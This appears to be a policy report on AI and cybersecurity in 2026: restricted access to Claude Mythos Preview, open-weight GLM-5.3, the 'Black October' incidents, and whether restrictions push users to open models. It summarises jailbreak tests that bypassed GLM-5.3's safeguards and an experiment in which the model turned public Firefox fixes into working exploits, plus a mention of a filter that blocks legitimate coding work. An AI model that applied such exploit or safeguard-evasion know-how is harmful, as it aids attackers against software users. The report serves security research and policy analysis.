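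Nobody has measured installation of the fixes for the Glasswing flaws. This matters because publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so someone who has not installed it can be in more danger than when nobody knew about the flaw. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities rose from 32 to 43 days, though it does not attribute the rise to Glasswing. System owners have strong reason to fix the flaws in the catalogue quickly because attackers are already using them, so the Glasswing fixes are probably not installed any faster.

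### Did access lead firms to find more?

Software companies were already finding more flaws with public AI models, so a rise in discoveries after April does not by itself show that Mythos Preview caused it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) therefore compares firms that had the model with firms that could not get it. Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, released the study in November as a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. It covers 177,104 vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all from the public catalogue CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

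Mosk counts thirteen firms as having access: the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using any of its models. Mosk follows both groups from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch.

His method is called difference-in-differences. It measures how much disclosures changed in each group and subtracts one change from the other. Suppose firms with access went from 100 disclosures to 220 while the others stayed at 100. The method would credit access with a rise of 120 percent. If the others had also risen to 220, it would credit access with nothing, because something else must have raised both. This works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. In Mosk's notation, the model is

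log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β × Glasswing_i × Post_t + ε_it

N_it is the number of flaws disclosed for firm *i* in month *t*. α_i accounts for each firm's usual level, and δ_t for months in which everyone discloses more. Glasswing_i × Post_t equals one when a firm has access and zero otherwise, so β measures the effect of access. ε_it covers everything else.

Mosk estimates that firms with access disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than they otherwise would have (β = 0.784; e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). Each firm had averaged 29 flaws a month, and access added about 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which can do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150 percent, or 23 more a month per firm.

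The extra disclosures included serious flaws. The number of disclosed flaws that an attacker can use over the internet without a password about doubled, as did the number that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of disclosures that had waited more than 90 days did not increase, so the firms were not clearing out old reports.

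The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. These are some of Mosk's alternative estimates, converted from coefficients to percentages.

| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms, main estimate | +119% |
| Same, with a method that gives more weight to firms with many flaws | +211% |
| Same, with a separate effect for the period since Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
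| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch one year earlier | −3% |

The last row checks the method against April 2025, when nothing like Glasswing happened, and Mosk finds no effect, as expected. The higher estimate in the second row reflects increases at Microsoft and Google. Microsoft disclosed about 100 flaws a month before the launch and an average of 592 a month from June to September, while Google went from about 70 to 671. The Linux Foundation's monthly average hardly changed, from 8.9 to 9.5.

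The third row separates the effect of Mythos Preview from that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February but Chinese firms also could not use. Roughly half of the original effect disappears. The test probably underestimates the effect of Mythos Preview, because it counts March under Opus 4.6 even though partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

The comparison with large non-Chinese firms comes closest to showing what privileged access added, because those firms could use the best public American models. But the estimate of 40 percent is uncertain. It is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in one of Mosk's two tests and narrowly misses that level in the other. It also covers only the first two months, before the effect reached its full size. It may be too low, because some of the 26 firms could have been among the more than 40 unnamed organisations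 that received the model in April.

Oracle was not a named launch partner, yet its disclosures rose from 28 a month to 67 in April and May, and then to 719 a month over the summer. It may have received Mythos Preview in June, or earlier without an announcement, or it may have found the flaws with other models. Mosk cannot tell which explanation is right, so he ends the comparison in May.

Chinese firms are a cleaner comparison group because none could obtain the model, but they are a poor match in other ways. Before the launch, the average Chinese firm disclosed less than one flaw a month. Five firms, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's total. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April, the effect of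 Glasswing would look larger than it was. Mosk looked for signs of tightening and found none. After the launch, Chinese firms published more of their own flaws, and more outside researchers received credit for finding flaws in their products. He cannot rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

### Who found the extra flaws?

If access to the model explains the rise, the firms' own security teams should account for much of it. Their finds grew fastest, from about 4 a month per firm to 32, but outsiders' reports rose from about 18 to 54. Outsiders account for about 42 percent of the rise and internal teams for 32 percent. The public record doesn't show who found the rest.

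Most of the growth in outside reports came from people and teams with no recorded finds in 2024. Mosk did not observe which tools they used. Public AI models may have helped many of them, in which case part of the rise would have happened without Glasswing. That possibility is a reason not to credit Mythos Preview with every extra disclosure, but the eightfold rise in internal finds is hard to explain without some new capability inside the firms.

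Established outside researchers behaved differently from the newcomers. They earn bug bounties, which large companies pay for reports of flaws, and they were now competing with in-house teams that had a better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers. He estimates that after the launch, someone who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Their chance of reporting anything in a given month stayed the same.

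This could spread the benefit of early access to companies that never had the model, because experienced people began checking those companies' code instead. But the fall is small, at about one flaw every two years even for the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code. Some of it may also continue a decline that began in 2025.

### Did defenders get there before attackers?

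Finding more flaws helps most if attackers would otherwise have used them. Mosk reports that attackers initially exploited 1.4 percent of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the share for Chinese firms. He writes in the abstract that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them.

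He is more cautious in the paper's section on attackers, where he calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers use can fall even if attackers do nothing different. Suppose a group of firms discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, or 1.4 percent. If the firms then disclose 1,200 more that no attacker ever uses, the share falls to 14 in 2,200, or 0.6 percent, but the firms' customers suffer as many attacks as before. Mosk calls this dilution and concludes that it explains the fall.

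Dilution also explains why the fall was largest for what he calls zero-days, flaws already under attack when they became public. Firms often learn of such a flaw by investigating an attack. Adding thousands of flaws that models found by reading code, with no attack involved in the discovery, therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

If defenders had been fixing flaws that attackers could use, the number of zero-days should also have fallen. It didn't, but this does not show that early access failed to prevent attacks. Before Glasswing began, attackers had already developed most of the exploits they used between April and September, so any benefit should come later. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so Mosk's six months of figures can rule out a doubling of attacks on their products, but not a moderate rise or fall.

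The result also depends on the comparison group. The fall is statistically significant only at one month after disclosure when measured against Chinese firms, and only at three months when measured against the 26 large non-Chinese firms. Attacks on Chinese products typically come to light 175 days after disclosure, whereas attackers were already using the typical exploited flaw at the Glasswing firms on the day it was disclosed. Mosk's main window includes only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms.

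There is some other evidence that the added flaws were worth removing. A public scoring system rated them about as likely to be exploited as earlier flaws, though its early scores depend mostly on the type of flaw. Defenders have also found some of the same flaws independently, which suggests that attackers could too. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes another case, in which AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

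VulnCheck criticizes Glasswing on the grounds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws may have been unimportant, or defenders may have fixed them in time, and the count alone cannot show which. Similarly, the absence of known misuse could not show whether OpenAI had been right to delay GPT-2.

Disclosing more flaws also gives attackers more information. The number of Glasswing firms' flaws with publicly available attack code rose by about two thirds, but attackers did not noticeably use more of them within three months. That is somewhat reassuring, but most of that period came before open models approached Mythos Preview, so the study provides little evidence about what attackers with such models would do.

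### Why fixes can be quick while the backlog grows

Mosk finds that firms with access did not become slower at fixing flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard shows thousands of unfixed ones. Both can be true because they measure different things, mostly in different software.

Mosk measured the speed of fixes in two ways. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys software flaws from researchers and reports them to the companies concerned, records the dates of each report and fix. Across 658 of these flaws, the Glasswing firms were no slower than before relative to other companies, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. He also checked how soon the teams behind four versions of Linux passed on fixes for flaws in Glasswing firms' software, and the median stayed at one day.

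Both measures cover only finished work, so they omit flaws that a company knows about but has neither fixed nor disclosed. Suppose a team can repair ten flaws a month and spends two weeks on each. If 100 reports arrive instead of ten, the average time for completed repairs stays at two weeks while the other 90 flaws wait.

Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws by late May. About 50 partners contributed to the second figure, so the two cover different groups, but the gap is so large that many flaws must still have been waiting to be disclosed.

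Large companies then began to work through the known flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 severe vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in June and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Companies usually publish a flaw with its fix, so the count suggests that they were fixing far more flaws than before as well as finding more. It does not show how many flaws remained, or how much Mythos Preview contributed compared with public models.

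Anthropic's experience with ordinary business customers also suggests that the maintainers' capacity matters more than the difficulty of repairs. In the first three weeks that Anthropic's Claude Security product was on sale, companies used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Open-source maintainers fixed fewer than a third as many of the flaws Anthropic reported in seven months. A company can tell its own engineers to make a repair, but most open-source projects depend on volunteers who have other jobs and must first check whether a stranger's report is correct.

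Projects often have very few of these volunteers. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. One university teacher maintains, without pay, the main time zone file that Linux systems use. The original maintainer of libxml2, which many programs use to read data files, stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little income. By May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes. Severe flaws that did get fixed took two weeks on average.

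The extra money and help that followed went more directly to repairs. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes, and that many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches. That month, Red Hat and its owner IBM began Lightwell, a project backed by $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that by October the project had fixed more than 400 flaws in widely used Java software. Its engineers also adapt fixes to older versions that companies still run, which removes a common reason for not installing them. Part of the service is only for paying customers, so small organisations that use the same software benefit less.

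Aspen Digital concludes that finding flaws is no longer the main constraint, and that giving defenders powerful models without the capacity to check the results produces "noise without signal". Anthropic had reached a similar view by May. This limits how much a longer restriction alone could have helped open-source software. Maintainers fixed about 100 of the reported flaws a month in both the summer and the autumn. At that rate, another three months would have added roughly 300 fixes.

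In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than three months later. Around then, the dashboard showed 421 open-source flaws fixed, out of more than 26,000 that Claude models had flagged. Many of the others were false alarms, duplicates or minor bugs, but nobody had yet checked most of them, and anyone with GLM-5.3 could search the same public code.

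## What happened once open models came close to the restricted ones?

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. Anyone who could rent enough computing power could then run a model that came close to Claude Mythos Preview on at least some hacking tests. Little seemed to change in September. In the second half of October, so many serious flaws and break-ins became public within a few days that people in the security industry began calling the month "Black October". But defenders working with closed models had found the most alarming flaws, and readers can seldom tell from published accounts of the break-ins whether the attackers used a model, or which one.

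### A quiet September

Before the release, Z.ai let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, Axios reported. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the published version's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws and, Kumari reports, found exploitable ones in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in these results.

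If they are right, criminals had a capable tool in September that would seldom refuse their requests. It is hard to find out whether any criminals used it. An attacker who runs a model on a private server has no account for the developer to inspect, and stolen data looks the same whichever tool the thief used.

Defensive use of GLM-5.3 has also become harder to follow. Z.ai kept a public ledger of flaws the model had found, but later took it down and said it would publish future findings through Chinese state databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

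### The events of Black October

The label spread on social media. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* describes a Reddit discussion in which one user called the previous 48 hours the most serious in cybersecurity history. People were counting newly disclosed flaws, which attackers may never have used, along with actual break-ins. Some of the break-ins were also old. Attackers tampered with the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program, between April and July, before GLM-5.3 was available.

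Two flaws in PHP caused the most alarm. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of the websites whose server-side language is known, and the flaws could let an outsider take control of a site's server. The maintainers announced on 20 October that an emergency update was coming and released it the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that two groups had found the flaws. Calif used OpenAI's frontier models through the company's Patch the Planet programme, and Google's security company Wiz used in-house models. Such an attack had seemed possible since 2004, but researchers had not managed to make one work.

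Details of the attack leaked before the update was ready. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* reports a statement by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, that thousands of users had tried to exploit the flaws as early as ten hours before the official announcement. Cloudflare later detected millions of attempts, though this does not show how many websites attackers took over. The US National Security Agency urged owners to install the fix at once or take their sites offline until they could. Many took their sites down, including government bodies in the United States and Britain.

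The defenders found the PHP flaws first, then lost much of their lead to the leak. The first update also left out older versions of PHP. Volunteers did much of the repair work, including the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý, who helped provide fixes for the older versions.

Defenders also used closed models in two other widely reported events. Microsoft issued its largest update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many of which Claude had apparently helped find. Another group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days and claimed a $250,000 reward for it, according to *AI #190*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi.

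Some attackers used AI as well. On 19 October, Reuters reported that a criminal had used autonomous AI agents to hack into more than 100 companies. Two days later, Microsoft said that a hacker had used an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. The Center for AI Safety describes both cases without naming the underlying models, so the cases show that attackers benefit from AI but not that they needed an open-weight model.

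The evidence that AI was behind a wave of attacks on Japanese and South Korean companies is weaker. The president of a Japanese security firm compared the attacks to carpet bombing and said that AI doesn't get tired. He may be right about the cause, but he was giving his impression rather than the findings of an investigation.

The costliest theft has no established link to AI. Wilson (2026), in *What happened in Black October?*, reports that thieves took $6.3 billion in digital currency from the Binance exchange, by far the largest theft of its kind, and that many people blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. Wilson also lists data thefts from Denmark's population registry, the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and false warnings of nuclear attack that hackers sent through Ukraine's emergency apps. He does not link any of these events to a particular AI tool.

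The table sets out what these accounts establish.

| Event | Known outcome | Use of AI | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two critical PHP flaws | Fix released; millions of attempted attacks; many sites offline as a precaution | Defenders found the flaws with it | OpenAI's closed models; Wiz's in-house models |
| Microsoft's record update | More than 1,400 flaws fixed | Apparently helped defenders find many of them | Claude, closed |
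| Complete attack on Chrome | Finders claimed a reward | Finders built the attack with it | ChatGPT, closed |
| Break-ins by AI agents | More than 100 companies | Attacker used it, according to Reuters | Not named |
| ARTEX attacks | Hundreds of organisations targeted | Attacker used it, according to Microsoft | Not named |
| GitLab flaw of the highest severity | Fix released | Not established | None identified |
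| Tampered version of LiteLLM | Quarantined within hours | Not established | None identified |
| Weak keys for eMudhra's website certificates | Researcher reported the risk of fake websites | Not established | None identified |
| French supermarket refrigerators | Attack disrupted cooling systems | Speculation only | None identified |
| Binance theft | $6.3 billion stolen | Not established | None identified |

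The refrigerator attack shows how easily a plausible use of AI can be mistaken for a proven one. Researchers at the security firm Claroty used AI to build working attacks on the same cooling systems in 28 minutes for about $6. This makes it plausible that the attackers used AI, but they could have done it another way.

Google's threat researchers found that monthly disclosures of flaws had doubled during 2026, and attributed the rise to AI. Disclosures increased at firms with Mythos Preview, which suggests that better tools for defenders would produce such a rise even if attackers did nothing new. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told reporters that AI mainly let attackers work faster and keep trying, and had not produced new attack paths or novel exploits.

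Responders kept up, but with difficulty. The Wall Street Journal reported that they were strained, and Kantrowitz's *Black October Shows Tech Giants Racing Toward a Preventable Disaster* describes defenders as exhausted and expecting a major catastrophe. Japan's government declared a "cyber-security state of emergency". By mid-November, the documented damage included large thefts and temporary outages, but Wilson saw no radical change in how much damage hackers could inflict. The main change he saw was that unskilled people could now cause serious damage.

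### How quickly GLM-5.3 could turn a fix into an attack

The clearest evidence of what an open model could do that October comes from an Epoch AI experiment on security fixes. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before users receive it, and a skilled reader can work out from the fix what was wrong. Exploiting this delay, called the patch gap, used to take either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a frontier model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the team tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it by itself.

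The researchers chose Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Its developer, Mozilla, describes security fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to the flaws. For each version they tested, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and everything public on that version's release date. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that they first told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the regular release, then gave it no further help. The model had to identify the security fixes and choose which flaws to use.

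GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page opened, with no click or download. A criminal could use the same access to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

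A criminal starting from nothing would probably pay more for the first attack. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. But much of that is a one-off cost, so later attacks would be much cheaper. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise, and no safeguards at Z.ai or any other company hosting the model blocked them.

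The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and all of them failed. The group that claimed the Chrome reward had succeeded using a closed model with human direction, so skilled attackers with better models may get further. Ament and colleagues also warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might change the result.

The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed both the flaw that the coming fix revealed and an unpublished one that got them past the browser's remaining protections. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. The use of an unpublished flaw also suggests that Meyers's remark about novel exploits describes what he had seen attackers do, not what an open model can do.

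Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose fixes for exploitable bugs appear in the public code evenly through the week, and each reaches users in the next update. An attacker who needs two days to turn a fix into an attack would be ready before the update for fixes published in the first five days of the cycle, or about 71 percent of them. An attacker who needs 12 hours would be ready for about 93 percent. With daily updates, the attacker who needs two days would never be ready before the update, but could still attack people who were slow to install it.

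Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users faster. Hiding source code protects software less than it used to. Anthropic has shown that Mythos could work out attacks from fixes to Windows, whose code is not public. Epoch AI has not tested whether open models can do the same.

Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak lead to more published fixes, but slow delivery of those fixes reduces the benefit. The researchers do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall, and their experiment could not have shown this.

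### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

In April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the consequences "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #2* that every alternative to a restricted release was "vastly worse".

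The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the danger was probably less serious than Anthropic suggested. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quotes a friend in cybersecurity who suspected the announcement was "overhyped", because outsiders could not check the test conditions or how much people had helped the model. Marcus still praised the company for holding the model back.

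Lambert made a more detailed case that month in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed models and open equivalents, but opposed using Mythos as a general reason to stop open models. He pointed out that an attacker needs hardware and good tools as well as the weights. He roughly guessed that running a model with eight trillion weights would take about 100 high-end chips, at around $10,000 a day. He concluded that an open Mythos would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager". He conceded that hacking might be the point at which publishing weights becomes morally doubtful, and said he did not know how much software defenders could repair during months of private access.

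The hardware argument now looks weaker. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many weights as Lambert's hypothetical model, and an attack on Firefox cost about $1,000. Even if Lambert guessed the size of Mythos correctly, Z.ai came close to some of Mythos's hacking results with a much smaller model.

By early October, Lambert had become more confident. In "The cyber risk discourse is broken", he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the feared level of capability and that little had visibly changed in the month since its release. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He thought there would have been more incidents, but that it would have looked like an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. He also said that the people warning about open models had made a falsifiable prediction that would probably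 prove wrong.

The lack of visible harm in September is weak support for his claim about April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, the first defenders had had Mythos Preview for about five months. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked on the day it was announced, those defenders would have had only a few weeks with it, and many others none. A month is also a short test, because victims often discover a break-in long after it happens.

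Black October came soon afterwards. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that his claim had drawn steady criticism. Some objected that people worried about frontier AI had never predicted a true disaster. In reply, he cited the statements by Wiblin and Anthropic, and argued that what matters is how the public and the government hear a warning, whatever its exact words. His critics have a point about Anthropic, which had written only that the consequences could be severe, but Wiblin did predict a disaster.

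Lambert largely stood by his view, though he said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. He used Epoch AI's Firefox attack as an example, since a criminal would also have to set up the malicious page and get people to visit it.

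Other writers dispute how reassuring that is. In the summer, Saxe had predicted in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an underground market in hosted open models and tools for running them would remove the technical obstacles for many kinds of attacker. By Wilson's account, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that people no longer need to know how to code to commit cybercrime, because they can strip the protections from a Chinese open model. The Firefox experiment partly supports him, as the model did most of the skilled work. But specialists had set up the experiment, and neither it nor the October break-ins show a novice doing the same.

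Mowshowitz accepted in late October that most of the important hacks so far had come from security testers and that no major damage had followed. But he wrote in thezvi's *AI #192* that people were living on "borrowed time".

### Three explanations for the mild outcome

If open models had in fact done little damage by mid-November, it may be because defenders used their early access in the months before GLM-5.3 to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. Glasswing's larger partners fixed many flaws and defenders found the PHP flaws first, which supports this explanation. But thousands of reported flaws in open-source software remained unfixed. Mozilla had also used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, a well-maintained browser, yet GLM-5.3 could still attack six later versions.

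Another explanation is that the threat was overstated. After finding a flaw and building an exploit, an attacker still has to reach victims, avoid detection and turn stolen access into money. If those steps are what limits criminals, a much better tool for building exploits adds only a little harm. Lambert holds a similar view, and it is consistent with Meyers's account of attackers using AI mainly for speed and persistence. But speed and persistence alone may be enough to do a lot of damage, as the break-ins at more than 100 companies suggest.

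The harm may also still be coming. Criminals need time to build tools around a new model, and victims need time to notice an attack. Prince expects two extraordinary years in which tools search the internet for flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that over the next two years hackers would very likely use AI to attack critical infrastructure faster and on a far larger scale. Predictions like these need to specify a date and a level of damage, because otherwise their supporters can respond to every quiet month by saying the harm is still to come.

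Researchers could test how much the defenders' work contributed by running GLM-5.3 against the versions of important programs in use in early April and those in use in late August, with the same budget and without access to the later fixes. If the model broke many of the April versions but few of the August ones, the repairs made during the window would explain much of the calm. If it broke about as many of both, the repairs had made little difference against this model, and the calm would need another explanation.

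Attack records would then help distinguish an overstated threat from a delayed one. For each confirmed break-in, investigators would need to report whether the attacker used AI, which model, and whether a fix for the flaw had been available. If the threat is delayed, confirmed attacks with open models should become more common and more damaging during 2027, especially on systems where fixes are missing or not installed. If it was overstated, such attacks should stay rare or minor even on those systems.

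The first useful records may take some time to appear. If attacks with GLM-5.3 took as long to surface as the 175 days Mosk found typical for Chinese firms' products, the earliest would become visible around February 2027. By then attackers will have other open models to choose from. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, with weights due in early November, and said it had deliberately limited the model's offensive hacking ability. If investigators record only that an attacker used AI, nobody will be able to tell whether the harm came from GLM-5.3, a later open model or a closed one.

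## Does restricting frontier models push users toward less safeguarded open ones?

Someone whom a developer turns away can download or rent an open model, and may then do the same thing where nobody filters requests or closes accounts. Any barrier, such as a refusal, a ban, a high price or a waiting list, can have this effect. It may reduce misuse on the developer's own service but increase misuse overall. That happens only if the barrier itself causes people to switch, and if those who switch do more harm with the open model than everyone turned away, including those who give up, would have done with the hosted one.

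Some commentators recommended switching to open models. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a newsletter essay from May 2026, advised readers who needed a model with hacking ability but could not get into Project Glasswing to build on DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek had released that model's weights 17 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Switching to open models directly increases misuse only when the people who switch intend to misuse them. A programmer who switches after a ban does no harm by doing so, and a security worker may keep defending the same systems with a weaker tool. Usage figures mostly describe programmers, so they are weak evidence of how attackers respond.

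### Other reasons to switch

Many people choose open models because they are cheaper. In June 2026, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Claude Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Analysts at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models, found Chinese open models 60 to 90 percent cheaper than the leading American ones (Fortune, 2026). In the first week of June, before anyone had gained or lost access to Fable 5, Chinese companies already handled about two thirds of OpenRouter's traffic.

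Open models also offer privacy and control. AISI notes that a privately run open model sends no data back to its developer, who cannot change or retire it. A company may value that control more after seeing a government take a hosted model away. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" models from outside the United States until Washington clarified its criteria. In such cases, restricting one model may lead users of another to switch, possibly months later.

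Refusals probably also account for some of the demand for open models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that people used open models mainly for roleplay and programming, and suggests that these models suit roleplay partly because commercial moderation restricts them less. Most of the roleplay is presumably harmless fiction, but it is a plausible example of safeguards pushing users toward open models.

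### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The closest thing to an experiment is the suspension of Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The American government ordered it without warning, so users did not choose when to leave. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. When a developer proposes a change to shared code, known as a pull request, Anthropic's programming tool can add a line naming the model that helped write it.

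Among pull requests that credited Claude, the share naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3 percent to 0.9 percent during the suspension, while 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. So people who kept using Claude mostly moved to the next best version. These figures don't measure how many people left Anthropic, because developers who moved to an open model would no longer be counted.

In Hua's wider count, 6.7 percent of all the pull requests these developers opened before Fable 5's release credited Claude. The share rose to 16.5 percent in the three days after the release, then returned to 6.7 percent during the suspension. If many developers had abandoned Claude, the share would probably have fallen below its earlier level. But more than nine in ten pull requests did not credit Claude, and Hua could not see which tool, if any, had produced them.

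The developers also had little reason to leave, because losing Fable 5 did not visibly slow their work. They averaged 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release. The share of their pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95 percent interval −1.4 to +4.3). Acceptance is a weak measure of quality, though, since developers accepted almost all of their own changes whichever model they used.

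Anthropic also made it easy for users to stay. aicentral reports in *Grounded* that the company's other models remained available, and that programs calling Fable 5 received an error message directing them to Opus 4.8. The suspension was therefore a test of what happens when people lose the best model but keep a good one from the same company. Someone who wants help with an attack is in a different position, because filters may block the request on all the leading hosted models.

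### Did GLM-5.2 take Fable 5's users?

OpenRouter's traffic does include moves between companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on that traffic, concludes that Anthropic lost business during the suspension, most of it to Z.ai's new open model, GLM-5.2. The last column of the table below is the sum of the post's figures for Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | Five Chinese companies together |
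|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8: before Fable 5 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15: Fable 5 released, then suspended | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22: GLM-5.2 released | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29: suspension continues | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

Z.ai's share rose and Anthropic's fell, but the five Chinese companies' combined share hardly changed, so much of GLM-5.2's traffic may have come from other Chinese models. The table leaves nearly 5 percent of the final week's traffic unassigned, so the combined share could have risen slightly. It also lists Z.ai's starting share as zero, although the post's daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, roughly 2 percent of the total.

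Anthropic's loss also looks smaller when measured from the week before Fable 5's release than from release week. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens to 32 trillion over June, so Anthropic handled over 20% more traffic in the last week of the month than in the first.

The daily figures suggest that the launch of GLM-5.2 caused some of Z.ai's growth. The order arrived on a Friday evening, and traffic to GLM-5.1 was below its usual level for the next three days. It jumped only on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter, and most of it moved to the new model within days. A popular new model would probably have gained users that week even if Fable 5 had stayed online, and the post has no comparison that could separate the effect of the launch from that of the order. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, because the service is built for choosing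 among them.

Z.ai benefited from the publicity. Gordon reports that its shares rose more than 30 percent on the Monday after the order, and that it announced that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". The attention may have brought it customers and investment, which could help it build better open models, but no one has measured this indirect effect.

### Why few developers went straight back

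In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, it appeared in only 26.9 percent of the Claude-credited pull requests in Hua's group. Anthropic had changed the product by then, so this low share isn't clear evidence of lasting damage from the ban. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* describes a new filter that Anthropic warned could block some legitimate programming work, and a cap that let subscribers use at most half their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

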